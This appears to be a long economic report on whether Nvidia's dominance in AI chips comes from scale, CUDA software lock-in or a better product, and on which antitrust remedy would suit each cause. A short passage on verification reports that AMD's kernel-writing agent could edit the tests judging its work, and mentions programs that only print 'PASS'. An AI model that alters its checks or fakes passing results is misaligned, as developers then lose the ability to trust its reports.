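### What still breaks on AMD's chips

SemiAnalysis runs AMD's ROCm software daily and reports more of its bugs than anyone else. In July 2026, Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that the performance of AMD's chips within a single server had improved greatly. In under 30 days, software fixes had made text delivery to each user up to 18 times as fast on one model, Kimi K2.5. On another, MiniMax M3, AMD had caught up with Nvidia's B200. With the help of AI agents, SemiAnalysis's own team of two or three engineers could also fix faults in the major serving engines,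 which it could not have done a few months earlier.

An 18-fold gain in a month also means the starting point was very poor. And by the time AMD had improved its single servers, large AI companies had moved on to spreading a model over many of them. They often run prefill and decode on separate machines. Many recent models are also made up of many sub-networks called experts, only a few of which are used for each word, and operators spread these across dozens of GPUs. Open software for Nvidia's chips has combined the two methods since early 2024. The first public recipes for AMD's chips came in January 2026, and many of AMD's multi-server set-ups still ran no better or only slightly better than a single server.

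Shan and colleagues found another case of methods failing in combination on DeepSeek-R1, the model whose maths score a bug had ruined before March. The fault appeared when AMD's chips distributed the model's experts and handled 64 requests at once. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell to about 80%, against about 94% at every other batch size they tried. AMD blamed rounding problems that only this batch size triggers and declined to prioritise a fix. In a worse version of the fault, which AMD corrected in June, the model wrote fluent answers that were all wrong.

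A user would not see a crash or an error message in either case, so only a test can catch such faults. Developers of a serving engine can block any code change until it passes a set of tests. AMD hoped to have at least 90% as many of these blocking tests for vLLM as Nvidia by its July conference, but it fell behind when managers moved the necessary machines to other work. Most companies run inference through a system called Kubernetes, where AMD's own network card had none of the nightly tests that Nvidia's had.

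Agents make the shortage of machines worse. An engineer who once needed a couple of servers for testing can now run dozens of agents, each of which needs GPUs to test its code. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355Xs for its developers in July and planned to add 6,000 more chips later in the year, but Shan and colleagues did not expect these additions to be enough.

### Why checking may now cost more than writing

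Each feature that a user can switch on or off doubles the number of combinations to test. Six features give 64 combinations, and testing each on ten models at eight batch sizes takes 5,120 runs. Developers have to repeat many of these runs when the software changes. The problem with DeepSeek-R1 appeared only at batch size 64, so tests at every other size would have missed it.

A small drop in accuracy is harder to detect than the fall from 94% to 80%. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so a score of 94% has a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points. A port that lowered the model's accuracy by half a point could easily go unnoticed in a single run, though a company that sells access to the model might care about losing that much.

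Developers also have to check that an agent's kernels pass their tests legitimately. AMD's kernel-writing agent, GEAK, could edit the tests used to judge its work, so its developers added a mode that discards those edits. Another AMD tool looks for programs that only print the word "PASS". Shan and colleagues write that "generating a kernel is the easy part, trusting the number is not." These examples are consistent with Bing Xu's view that verification is the main bottleneck.

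In the earlier example, a port costs $30 million and saves $5,000 on each chip. Suppose $20 million of that cost is for writing code and $10 million is for checking it. This split is invented to show what happens if agents make only the writing cheaper.

| | Writing | Checking | Total | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers do everything | $20m | $10m | $30m | 6,000 |
| Agents cut writing by 90% | $2m | $10m | $12m | 2,400 |
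| Agents also halve checking | $2m | $5m | $7m | 1,400 |

In the second case, the cost of writing almost disappears, but the total cost falls by only 60%, and checking accounts for five-sixths of the remainder. A buyer that needs 2,000 chips would still stay with Nvidia.

Nvidia's customers do much of its software testing for free. When one customer reports a bug, Nvidia can fix it for the rest, so each new user makes CUDA a little more reliable for the others. Software that an AI agent has just written lacks this history of use, even if it has all the same functions. If agents make it cheap to rewrite old code for another chip, that switching cost could therefore fall while the network effect remains.

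Chris Lattner, whose company Modular makes AI software for several brands of chip, calls the claims about agents "very overblown". He argues that writing code is a small part of building software and that the hard part is tuning it for real use. Agents also have few public examples of chip software to learn from. Lattner has a financial interest in the question, since agents could one day do for free what Modular sells, though he would also gain if developers relied less on CUDA.

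His objection is a good answer to the 10-hour rebuild. Meta's results are harder for him to explain, because its agents tuned kernels for production. The agents used rules that experts had written first, which supports his point about scarce knowledge, but the experts had to write each rule only once. Nvidia can also use agents, and says it already does to develop CUDA faster, so cheaper programming will not automatically close the gap.

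### Inference moves more easily than training

Inference is clearly the easier job to move. A company can tune its software for one model and then run that model millions of times. It can compare the answers from both chips, move a small part of its traffic first and switch back to Nvidia if something goes wrong. Marshall Choy of Rebellions, a Korean start-up that makes AI chips, told reporters that CUDA "is no longer a factor" in inference, but the fault in DeepSeek-R1 suggests this is too strong.

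Meta followed this order. It began using AMD's chips for inference in 2024 and now has hundreds of thousands of them. Models that can run on AMD's GPUs account for more than 60% of Meta's production models, weighted by the computing resources they use. Training came later, and Zhang and colleagues give several reasons it was harder. The chips must work in step during training, so a weakness in AMD's communication library slows all of them. Training also needs extra kernels to work out how each weight should change. And researchers try so many versions of a model that engineers cannot tune each one by hand, so the software has to be fast without manual tuning.

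AMD's communication library was at first half as fast as Nvidia's in Meta's tests, and months of work brought it to within 10 to 15% of Nvidia's speed. With all the improvements, ten recommendation models trained on AMD's MI350X at an average of 101% of the speed of Nvidia's B200, though individual models ranged from 82% to 130%. The comparison somewhat favors AMD because Meta limits its B200s to 750 watts so that it can cool them with air, while Nvidia's standard version uses 1,000 watts, the same as Meta's MI350Xs.

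These jobs were also small, using between 8 and 128 GPUs each, whereas training a leading language model may take tens of thousands working together for weeks. Zhang and colleagues say they have trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs but have not yet published the results. Anthropic's port did not involve training.

A mistake also does more damage in training. A faulty inference kernel spoils some answers until someone fixes it, but a faulty training kernel puts errors into the model's weights, which every later step builds on. Meta checked its work by training the same models on both makes of chip and comparing the results, which differed by less than 0.3% on the main measure of error. A company can afford to run a 64-GPU job twice, but for its largest model it would have to pay for its most expensive run twice, so it will probably compare only the early stages or stay with the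 chips it already trusts.

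## Telling the two explanations apart

The cost of porting software shows that CUDA can deter a buyer from switching, but not how much of Nvidia's business depends on this. An authority can get closer to an answer by comparing what each explanation predicts with what happens. The table does this for five signs, each of which is useful only if the two predictions differ.

| Sign | Natural monopoly | Software lock-in | Better product | Exclusionary conduct | Observed |
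|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's gross margin | High, because rivals have higher costs | High, even after rivals' chips catch up | High, but falls as rivals catch up | High while the conduct lasts | About 75%; Nvidia expects 71–72% next quarter |
| Nvidia's share as the market grows | Falls, unless research budgets grow as fast | Falls slowly, or holds if new users follow old ones | Follows the performance gap | Holds while the conduct lasts | Perhaps slipping, mainly among large buyers |
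| First buyers to leave | Those that can afford to design a chip | Those with large orders or little CUDA code | Those whose work suits another chip | Those too important for Nvidia to punish | The largest, mostly for inference |
| Discount a rival must offer | More than a small rival can afford | Largest for buyers with much CUDA code and few chips | Equal to the performance gap, for everyone | Enough to replace what Nvidia would withdraw | Perhaps a third for TPUs; AMD adds shares for two giants |
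| Where Nvidia is shut out | One local firm takes over, at a higher cost | A slow start, then local software improves | Buyers accept worse chips and return if they can | Rivals grow quickly | Several local firms grow, but Nvidia leads in training |

### Nvidia's margin over two years

The first two rows below come from the results Nvidia (2025) reported in November 2025, and the third from those it reported a year later. Operating expenses are mostly research and development.

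| Quarter to | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating expenses as a share of revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1bn | 74.6% | 12.2% | 62.3% |
| October 2025 | $57.0bn | 73.4% | 10.2% | 63.2% |
| October 2026 | $115.8bn | 74.8% | 7.9% | 66.9% |

Revenue more than tripled, while the gross margin hardly changed. The margin fell sharply only once, to 61.0% in the quarter to April 2025, when Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on the H20, a chip it had designed for China and could no longer freely sell there. Nvidia said the margin would have been 71.3% without the charge.

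Nvidia's operating expenses fell as a share of revenue, which is an economy of scale, and Nvidia kept the saving as profit. If a newcomer could easily have undercut it, Nvidia should have had to accept lower margins and pass some of the saving on to customers. A natural monopolist can also keep such a saving if potential rivals stay out because they expect a price war, but several rivals have already entered this market.

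Customers can benefit from new chips even when Nvidia's margin stays steady. According to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the company takes in about $25 billion per gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which includes more of Nvidia's other equipment. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin produces 30 times as much output per megawatt as the last version of Blackwell. Even if it produced only three times as much, customers would pay Nvidia a little over half as much per unit of output. That supports the better-product explanation, although comparing two Nvidia chips cannot show how far the company is ahead of its rivals.

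On the August call, Nvidia blamed memory prices for the coming fall in its margin to 71–72%, and said price rises would bring it back to 72–73% the following year. A chip that sells for $100 and costs $25 has a margin of 75%. If the margin falls to 71.5% at the same price, the cost has risen to $28.50. If costs stopped there, a price of about $103.60 would bring the margin to 72.5%, and Nvidia would earn about as many dollars per chip as before. Nvidia expects memory prices to keep rising, so its actual price increase may be larger.

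Nvidia's ability to raise prices is weak evidence about the cause of its power. Memory costs are rising for its rivals too, so even a competitive industry would pass much of the increase on to customers. Demand also exceeds supply. In August, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales would double in the following year, but Nvidia expected to have enough supply to grow by only about 70%. A company that sells everything it can make will have a high margin under any of the four explanations. The margin will be more informative once the shortage ends, which Nvidia does not expect before early 2028.

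### Which customers are drifting away

A fall in Nvidia's share would also be consistent with both explanations. As the market grows, it has room for more chip designers, so a natural monopolist would lose some share. More buyers also become large enough to recover the cost of porting their software, so a firm protected by switching costs would lose some share too. If newcomers keep choosing Nvidia, the reason could be a strong network effect or a better product.

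The mix of customers is more useful. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia earned $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from its other data-centre customers, according to secwatch.observer. Sales to the other customers grew by 195% in a year. The published totals imply that sales to hyperscalers grew by about 71%, and that the other customers' share of data-centre revenue rose from 31% to 44%.

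Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than doubled its capital spending over roughly the same period. If other hyperscalers did the same, the largest buyers are spending a smaller share of their budgets on Nvidia. But hyperscalers also rent capacity from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, and Nvidia counts those chips among its other sales. In the latest quarter, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers also grew by about 23%, compared with 19% for its other sales.

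Nearly every explanation predicts that large buyers will leave first. The behaviour of small companies that have no CUDA code would help to separate the explanations. These companies face almost no switching cost, so if they still choose Nvidia, the reason must be a network effect, a better product or Nvidia's terms.

Nvidia says these buyers want a complete system. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in August that customers outside the hyperscalers "don't buy custom chips" and that most companies lack the skill to combine parts from different suppliers. He had an interest in describing his customers as satisfied, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, a rival whose chips ran every CUDA program perfectly would still lose these buyers unless it also offered a working data centre.

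Nvidia's help with financing complicates this. The company guarantees some neoclouds a minimum income from part of a new data centre and takes a share of the rental revenue above that minimum. The guarantee makes lenders more willing to fund the data centre, so a neocloud that chose AMD might have to pay more to borrow. Some of Nvidia's fast growth among smaller customers may therefore come from cheaper finance rather than from its chips or software.

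### Google's TPUs outside Google

Outside sales of TPUs make it easier to distinguish the cost of designing a chip from the cost of switching to one. A company that buys or rents TPUs does not have to design a chip, so its decision should depend on the TPUs' price and performance and on the work of moving its software.

*Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Google had begun selling TPUs as hardware but was keeping most of them for itself. The same month, *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) described an effort to win over companies that Nvidia had helped to build. In October, Oracle announced that it would offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027, the first major cloud company besides Google to do so.

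Limited supply has held back Google's TPU sales. StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript and summary of Alphabet's July earnings call, reports that TPUs go first to the company's own work on advanced AI. Alphabet expected little revenue from TPU sales in 2026 and much more in 2027. Part of Nvidia's past share therefore reflects Google's decision to keep its chips for its own use, and none of the four explanations covers that decision.

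Anthropic's stock-market filing lists $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom and $114.5 billion of spending with Google Cloud. Anthropic also estimates that it could spend another $125–150 billion on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds these up to roughly $400 billion, about half of the company's total computing commitments. This count is generous because the filing does not break out how much of the Google Cloud spending is for TPUs, and the 2028–2031 spending is only an estimate. The Broadcom leases are about a fifth of total computing commitments.

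Anthropic has used several makes of chip for years, so CUDA does little to lock it in. Its purchases from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and now AMD therefore suggest what a leading AI company buys when it can choose fairly freely. If Nvidia's chips were better value for every kind of work, Anthropic would have little reason to spend so much on the others, except that it cannot get enough chips from any one supplier. Google's stake in Anthropic might have influenced the choice, but Nvidia has a stake too.

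Meta is a better test of lock-in because it created PyTorch, which engineers tuned for years on Nvidia's chips. By October 2026, Meta was running AI models in production on TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. The serving engines SGLang and vLLM used to need Google's JAX framework to run on TPUs, but new versions work directly with PyTorch, and most models need no rewriting.

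In December, Bloomberg reported that Meta was close to leasing 375 megawatts of TPUs for five years from Crux AI, a venture backed by Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone. The lease would take three-quarters of the capacity Crux plans to offer in 2027. *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Meta was also near a separate deal with Google Cloud. The terms could still change.

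Large orders followed soon after the software improved, which looks like lock-in weakening. But Meta was already in talks about TPUs in February 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported, and Google had few to sell before then. The prospect of a large order may have prompted the software work. Either way, a buyer of Meta's size can get a software barrier removed, and smaller PyTorch users can then benefit, at least from the new version of vLLM, which is open source.

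OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs, according to a report by The Information that Parekh summarises, and has advertised for an engineer to lead the tuning of its models for them. Yet Huang wrote in August that OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. Large buyers like OpenAI are adding suppliers while still buying from Nvidia, so Nvidia's market share can fall even if it keeps all its customers.

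OpenAI rented TPUs in 2025. It later reached a new agreement with Nvidia, and said it had no current plans to use TPUs. Nvidia may simply have made a better offer, which would be ordinary competition. The agreement would be exclusionary if it depended on OpenAI avoiding rival chips, but we can't tell from the order of events whether it did.

### What rivals pay to win a customer

The discount a rival has to offer is a more direct measure of what keeps customers with Nvidia. Morgan Stanley's Brian Nowak expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems for $84 billion in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. That is about $26 billion a gigawatt, roughly a third less than the $40 billion a gigawatt for Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

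The gap is only a rough guide, because Nvidia's figure is for a customer that also buys its networking and other equipment. The gap's meaning also depends on performance. If a gigawatt of TPUs did a third less work than a gigawatt of Rubins, the buyer would get no discount. If it did the same work, Google might have to charge the lower price to persuade companies to leave CUDA.

Nowak also expects Google to earn a gross margin of 30% on these sales. On his figures, supplying a gigawatt of TPUs would cost Google about $18 billion. Nvidia's cost per gigawatt would be about $11 billion at the margin it forecasts for next year. But Google's cost includes the profits of Broadcom, its design partner, while Nvidia does the equivalent work itself, so the profit on it appears in Nvidia's own margin. The cost gap is therefore weaker evidence for the scale explanation than it seems.

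Google's 30% margin counts against the idea that the shortage alone lets any accelerator supplier charge four times its costs, because Google sells into the same shortage and uses the same foundry. Google may be accepting a low margin to attract its first large customers, as the theory of switching costs predicts for a new supplier.

AMD's discounts are much larger. Shan and colleagues estimate that its stock options for OpenAI and Meta would be worth 105% of the chips' price if they paid out in full, in which case AMD would in effect have paid the two companies to take its chips. But a buyer that saw a one-in-four chance of a full payout, and expected nothing otherwise, would value the options at about 26% of the chips' price.

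Lock-in can explain little of this. At Google's price per gigawatt, a two-gigawatt order would cost about $52 billion. Even if porting the buyer's software cost $1 billion, more than 30 times the figure in the earlier example, it would add only about 2% to the bill.

**Weaker hardware** explains more, at least at Meta. Most of Meta's MI455X orders are for a custom version with half the computing dies and half the memory stacks. The teams that run its recommendation systems chose this version. According to Shan and colleagues, TBD Lab, which develops Meta's most advanced models, does not want it and would much prefer Nvidia's Rubin. Shan and colleagues expect the full MI455X to compete well with Rubin. TBD Lab objects to the custom chip itself, so opening CUDA would not change its mind.

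**Financing** explains OpenAI's deal better than Meta's. Nvidia says the leading AI labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support. It has invested nearly $50 billion in them and supports some of their borrowing, so AMD has to compete with Nvidia's money as well as its chips. Options that OpenAI can turn into cash help it pay for the racks. Meta got a similar deal, but it planned to spend $115–135 billion on capital projects in 2026 and hardly needs such help.

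AMD may also be paying for the wider benefits of an early customer. A huge order spreads AMD's research costs over more chips, and the customer's engineers can improve ROCm for everyone else, as Meta's have done. In that case, the value of the options reflects what OpenAI and Meta are worth to AMD, which could be far more than it costs them to switch. The owner of a new platform has a reason to make such payments whether its main disadvantage is small scale or a small network, so the options don't show which matters more.

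Anthropic's agreement with AMD appears to involve a much smaller incentive. AMD's investment of up to $5 billion is about a tenth of the cost of two gigawatts at Google's price, and AMD will get a stake in return. Anthropic may have needed less persuasion because its port was quick. It also signed after OpenAI and Meta, when AMD had less need to prove demand for its chips.

An authority could learn more from the prices AMD offers to ordinary buyers. Suppose two companies want the same number of chips for the same work, but only one has years of CUDA code. If AMD has to offer that company a bigger discount, the extra discount is a fair measure of its switching cost. An authority with the power to demand sales records could look for such pairs.

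### China without Nvidia's best chips

China is the closest thing to a natural experiment, because American export controls and Chinese policy have pushed Nvidia out of much of a large market. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's H200 chip sales to customers in China were less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing products there in its forecasts.

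This is hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. If half of them had been H200s sold directly in that quarter, the price would have been less than $2,700 each, far too low for that chip. Most of IDC's total must be other models or chips that reached China through other countries. Nvidia's 34% share in China may therefore overstate how much it can still sell there openly.

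Nvidia could still sell some weaker chips in China in late 2025. But large orders "never materialized", its finance chief Colette Kress said that November. She blamed geopolitics and growing competition, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). If CUDA had locked in Chinese companies, they should have been eager to buy. This is weak evidence against lock-in, though, because Beijing was steering them towards domestic chips.

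Chinese suppliers have grown in Nvidia's absence. Huawei aimed to produce 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and its smaller rival Cambricon planned to triple its output to 500,000. TechNode reported in December 2026 that the AI developer DeepSeek had published the code it uses to run models on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek said its V4.1 Flash model was already serving substantial live traffic on Huawei's newer Ascend 950.

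Several chip designers survive in a market much smaller than the world's, which is evidence against a strong natural monopoly in design. If one firm had a decisive cost advantage, it should be driving out the others. But state support and a shortage of chips could keep inefficient firms in business for years.

Chinese chips are also expensive to make. At Huawei's reported yield of 20%, the manufacturer has to make five chips to get one good one. At a yield of 80%, it would need 1.25, so the silicon in each working chip would cost a quarter as much. This extra cost comes from SMIC's older manufacturing process, so merging the Chinese designers would not remove it.

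DeepSeek's experience shows that a determined company can move its inference away from CUDA. But it had unusually good reasons to try, and the change has taken about four years, counting from the first American export controls in October 2022. A company that can still buy Nvidia's best chips might not think the same effort worthwhile. Nvidia also still leads in China in training the most advanced models, but either better hardware or mature software could explain that lead, so it doesn't help tell the two explanations apart.

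Lifting the controls would be a better test, provided the Chinese government let companies choose freely. Companies like DeepSeek have already paid to move their inference software. If they went back to Nvidia for inference, old switching costs could not be the reason, and the most likely reason would be a better product. If they stayed with Huawei at similar prices and performance, that would suggest software can lock customers in to Huawei too.

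### A verdict for each part of the market

The best explanation differs from one part of the market to another.

| Part of the market | Best explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream manufacture | Scale in lithography; know-how and scarcity elsewhere | Public data on costs are thin |
| Chip design | A better product | Nvidia's scale also lowers its costs |
| Large buyers | A better product and scarce supply | Finance and contracts may tie buyers to Nvidia |
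| Small buyers | Software lock-in and demand for complete systems | Few public data on prices or switching |
| Training | Software lock-in and a better product | Few companies have tried to switch at full scale |
| Inference | A better product and scarce supply | Multi-server software for rival chips is still immature |

None of the five signs can isolate exclusionary conduct, so it is not listed as a best explanation. Nvidia has secured a site at Portsmouth, Ohio, that will host only its chips, and OpenAI will use the first 4.25 gigawatts. OpenAI still plans to buy TPUs, so the site is exclusive to Nvidia but the customer is not. An authority would need to read the contracts to find out whether Nvidia penalises customers who use rival chips.

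Natural monopoly convincingly explains concentration only in lithography. In chip design, Nvidia's experience with whole racks explains its lead better than the cost of a second design team.

Software lock-in is weakest among large buyers, because porting costs little compared with what they spend on chips. It should be strongest among small buyers, who also cannot get Google or AMD to write software for them, but this conclusion rests more on comparing costs than on observed behaviour. Many small buyers rent their chips, and Oracle's TPU rentals may soon provide evidence of whether they will switch when a cloud provider they already know offers an alternative.

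Inference has moved furthest from CUDA. Meta runs it on TPUs, and DeepSeek runs it on Huawei's chips. In training, the most useful comparison is between companies with different software histories. Google and Anthropic have trained leading models on TPUs, so it is possible to do so without Nvidia's hardware. Meta has long used Nvidia's chips and still relies on them for its most advanced models. This difference is the best evidence in the industry for software lock-in, although Meta might also be staying because it expects Nvidia's Rubin chips to be faster.

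## Why the remedy depends on the cause

A hypothetical market shows how much a mismatched remedy can cost. Buyers need 10 million chips a year regardless of price, and each chip costs $10,000 to make. One incumbent supplies them all, and a rival will enter if it expects to cover its costs with half the market. None of these figures is an estimate for Nvidia.

Let *c* be the cost of making a chip, *F* the yearly cost of design, *Q* the number of chips sold and *s* the switching cost per chip. The incumbent can charge up to

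*c* + *F* / (*Q*/2) + *s*

before a rival enters. The first two terms are the rival's average cost. The third is the discount it must offer to win customers, as in Farrell and Klemperer's model.

### One price, several causes

| | Scale case | Lock-in case |
|---|---|---|
| Design cost per year | $60bn | $5bn |
| Switching cost per chip | $0 | $12,000 |
| Average cost with one firm | $16,000 | $10,500 |
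| Average cost with two equal firms | $22,000 | $11,000 |
| Highest price that keeps rivals out | $22,000 | $23,000 |

The two markets look much the same to an outside observer. Each has a single supplier, and therefore an HHI of 10,000, with a gross margin of about 55%. They differ most clearly in the design budget, which is 27% of revenue in the scale case and 2% in the lock-in case.

In the scale case, a price cap at $16,000 covers all the incumbent's costs and saves buyers $6,000 a chip, or $60 billion a year. Bringing in a second firm instead would use that $60 billion for a second design, and buyers would still pay $22,000.

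In the lock-in case, a second chip design costs little, and the price is high because switching to another supplier is expensive for buyers. If an interoperability remedy cuts the switching cost from $12,000 to $2,000 a chip, the highest price the incumbent can charge falls to $13,000, and buyers save $100 billion a year. Porting software for $30 million works out to $12,000 a chip for a buyer of 2,500 chips and less for a larger buyer, so the lock-in case describes small buyers better than large ones.

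A better product could produce the same $23,000 price. If switching were free but buyers valued the incumbent's chip at $12,000 more than the rival's, the rival would again have to charge $12,000 less. Exclusionary conduct would have the same effect if the incumbent retaliated against customers who bought from the rival, costing them $12,000 a chip. An interoperability remedy would not lower the price in either case.

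### Swapping the remedies

| Price per chip | Scale case | Lock-in case |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $22,000 | $23,000 |
| Cap at one firm's average cost | $16,000 | $10,500 |
| Interoperability remedy | $22,000 | $13,000 |

When economies of scale cause the concentration, requiring interoperability changes nothing, because switching is already free and a rival still needs $22,000 a chip to break even. Buyers lose $60 billion for every year the authority pursues interoperability instead of a price cap. The mistake is at least easy to notice, since no rival appears and the price does not move.

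A price cap in the lock-in case is a more tempting mistake because it saves buyers $125 billion a year, more than interoperability does. But it keeps rivals out, because a rival needs $11,000 a chip even when switching is free, and the capped price is $10,500. With a switching cost of $12,000, a rival would have to pay customers $1,500 a chip to take its product. The regulation would also never end, because the price could return to $23,000 if the regulator lifted the cap.

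A looser cap of $14,000 would do less damage. It would save buyers $90 billion a year and still leave room for a rival once the switching cost fell below $3,000. British regulators imposed a related remedy in 2001 on NAPP, a drug company that charged hospitals less than a tenth of what it charged for follow-on prescriptions outside them. According to Farrell and Klemperer, the regulator capped the follow-on price and also limited it to five times the hospital price.

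### What happened when switching became cheaper

Two changes to American telephone rules help test the lock-in case. Before May 1993, a business that switched toll-free suppliers had to give up its number, even if the number was printed on all its catalogues and business cards. Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* compares AT&T's contracts before and after businesses could keep their numbers, using contracts without toll-free service as a control group. The change cut toll-free prices by about 14% for the average customer, even though the market was growing fast and so gave firms many new customers to compete for.

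Mobile customers gained the same right in November 2003. Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025) found in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* that access fees fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract. Carriers with larger market shares cut their prices more.

Both reductions are far smaller than the 43% in the invented market. Phone companies already had rivals, and losing a phone number was only one of the costs of switching. Cabral's *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices* gives a theoretical reason to expect a larger effect where one firm dominates. In the model, switching costs weaken competition further where it is already weak, although they strengthen it where it is already strong.

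The toll-free case also differs from accelerators in who gains most. AT&T cut prices more on its larger contracts, which Viard takes as a sign that large users were more locked in. Opening CUDA should instead help small buyers more, because porting costs them more per chip.

### When scale and lock-in combine

Switching costs can make an economy of scale harder to overcome. Suppose design costs $30 billion a year, and a rival can win only a quarter of the market because the other buyers have too much old code to move. The rival would sell 2.5 million chips at an average cost of $22,000, so the incumbent could charge as much as in the scale case. If interoperability let the rival compete for half the market, its average cost would fall to $16,000, and buyers would save $60 billion a year.

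One firm supplying everyone would have an average cost of $13,000. A price cap at that level would save buyers another $30 billion a year but drive the rival out, so the authority would have to decide whether having a competitor is worth that much.

Farrell and Klemperer add that even new customers may avoid a supplier that can survive only at a large scale, because they could be stranded if it failed. They argue that scale combined with switching costs can justify stricter antitrust scrutiny. In 2001, for example, Britain's Competition Commission blocked a merger between the banks Lloyds TSB and Abbey National, although Abbey National had only 5% of personal banking. New banks would have found it hard to enter, and small existing banks tended to compete more aggressively than large ones.

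The causes can also differ between stages of the supply chain. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 2,030 for chip-design software, compared with about 10,000 for lithography, so one remedy is unlikely to suit both. A bottleneck at one stage can defeat a remedy at another. If a rival in the lock-in case could get only 500,000 chips packaged, its average cost would be $20,000. The incumbent could then charge nearly as much as before, even if switching were free.

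### If the remedy slows innovation

The analysis so far has assumed that the chip stays the same. But a capped firm that recovers its design costs and earns nothing extra for a better chip has less reason to improve it. Suppose that in the scale case performance per chip improves by 30% a year without a cap and 20% with one. The cap makes computing cheaper at first, but after about four years buyers would pay more for the same amount of computing than they would without the cap.

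In the lock-in case, the cap starts with a smaller advantage over interoperability, $10,500 against $13,000. If the cap slowed improvement and interoperability did not, the cap would lose that advantage in less than three years. These results depend heavily on the size of the slowdown. If the cap reduced improvement only from 30% to 27%, buyers in the scale case would stay ahead for more than 13 years.

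Interoperability could also discourage investment, because it takes away some of the profit a firm expected from its platform. Farrell and Klemperer doubt that this effect does much harm and think it might even improve efficiency. Their argument is more convincing for spending meant to trap customers than for spending on CUDA's libraries, which also made Nvidia's chips more useful. But a new rival can speed up innovation, as when AMD's design pushed Nvidia to raise Rubin's memory speed.

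### When to wait

Waiting makes sense if the problem is likely to shrink before a remedy can take effect. Suppose the $12,000 switching cost is falling by 30% a year and an interoperability order would take two years to take effect. By then the cost would be $5,880. If the order cut it to $2,000, buyers would save about $69 billion over the next four years, after which the order would make almost no difference. If the cost were falling by only 10% a year, the same order would save them about $254 billion over the same period.

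Real switching costs are probably falling. Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, describes open-source software from Google and Meta that lets PyTorch models run on TPUs. EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026) reports that Amazon opened a public beta of TorchNeuron, for its Trainium chips, at about the same time. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says that coding agents and his company's programming language, TileLang, have made AI software easier to develop, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026). Buyers are responding, and one analyst cited by Parekh expects $138 billion of TPU sales in 2028.

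Switching away from Nvidia will still take some work. Google itself says some models may need design changes or custom kernels to get the most from TPUs. Nvidia argues that inference and AI agents will increase the need to tune hardware and software together. It has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, porting could become easy while matching Nvidia's performance remains difficult.

Waiting can also work in the scale case. If the market doubled to 20 million chips and design still cost $60 billion, two equal firms would each have an average cost of $16,000, so growth would lower the highest price as much as the cap did. But if design costs also doubled, as Sutton's theory suggests they might, the price could stay at $22,000.

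The main danger of waiting is that a temporary lead becomes permanent. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) warns that rapid progress in AI and preferential partnerships, especially with suppliers of chips and cloud services, may give a handful of companies "definitive advantages". An authority that waits should therefore keep collecting data on prices and contracts and acting against exclusionary deals. The OECD's earlier paper on AI infrastructure also recommends close monitoring, with a mix of enforcement and advocacy.

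### The order of decisions

For accelerators, a sensible order would be:

1. Identify which buyers have a problem, and at which stage of the supply chain. A remedy for universities that rent GPUs may be useless to Meta, and neither may need the remedy that suits lithography.
2. Stop any exclusionary conduct. While it continues, the absence of rivals says little about scale or lock-in.
3. Ask what buyers with no CUDA code choose when rival chips and software are available. If they pay more for Nvidia because its chips do more work, leave the price alone.
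4. Estimate the switching cost and how fast it is falling. Wait if it will probably be low before an order could take effect, and set a date to look again. Otherwise, make switching easier.
5. Consider a price cap if switching is cheap and rivals still cannot cover their costs. Where the evidence for scale is already strong, go straight to this step, because a detour through interoperability only delays the savings.

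The authority should also decide in advance what would make it change course.

| Choice | Warning sign | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interoperability | Code moves easily, but prices do not fall | Scale, a better product or scarce supply |
| Price cap | Rivals cancel new chips, or the incumbent cuts research | The cap is too low |
| Ban on a practice | The practice stops, but customers' choices do not change | The practice was not what kept them |
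| Waiting | Only the largest buyers find it cheaper to leave | Small buyers still face high switching costs |

During a shortage, buyers have to queue for chips if a cap holds the price below what they would pay. A cloud company that gets chips at the capped price may still charge its own customers the full market rate, so the authority should check rental prices as well as chip prices.

An interoperability remedy may lower prices before it takes effect. Viard found that contracts signed after regulators announced toll-free number portability, but before it began, included part of the eventual price cut. If Nvidia's long-term contracts did not become cheaper as a firm interoperability deadline approached, that would be an early warning that the remedy might not work.

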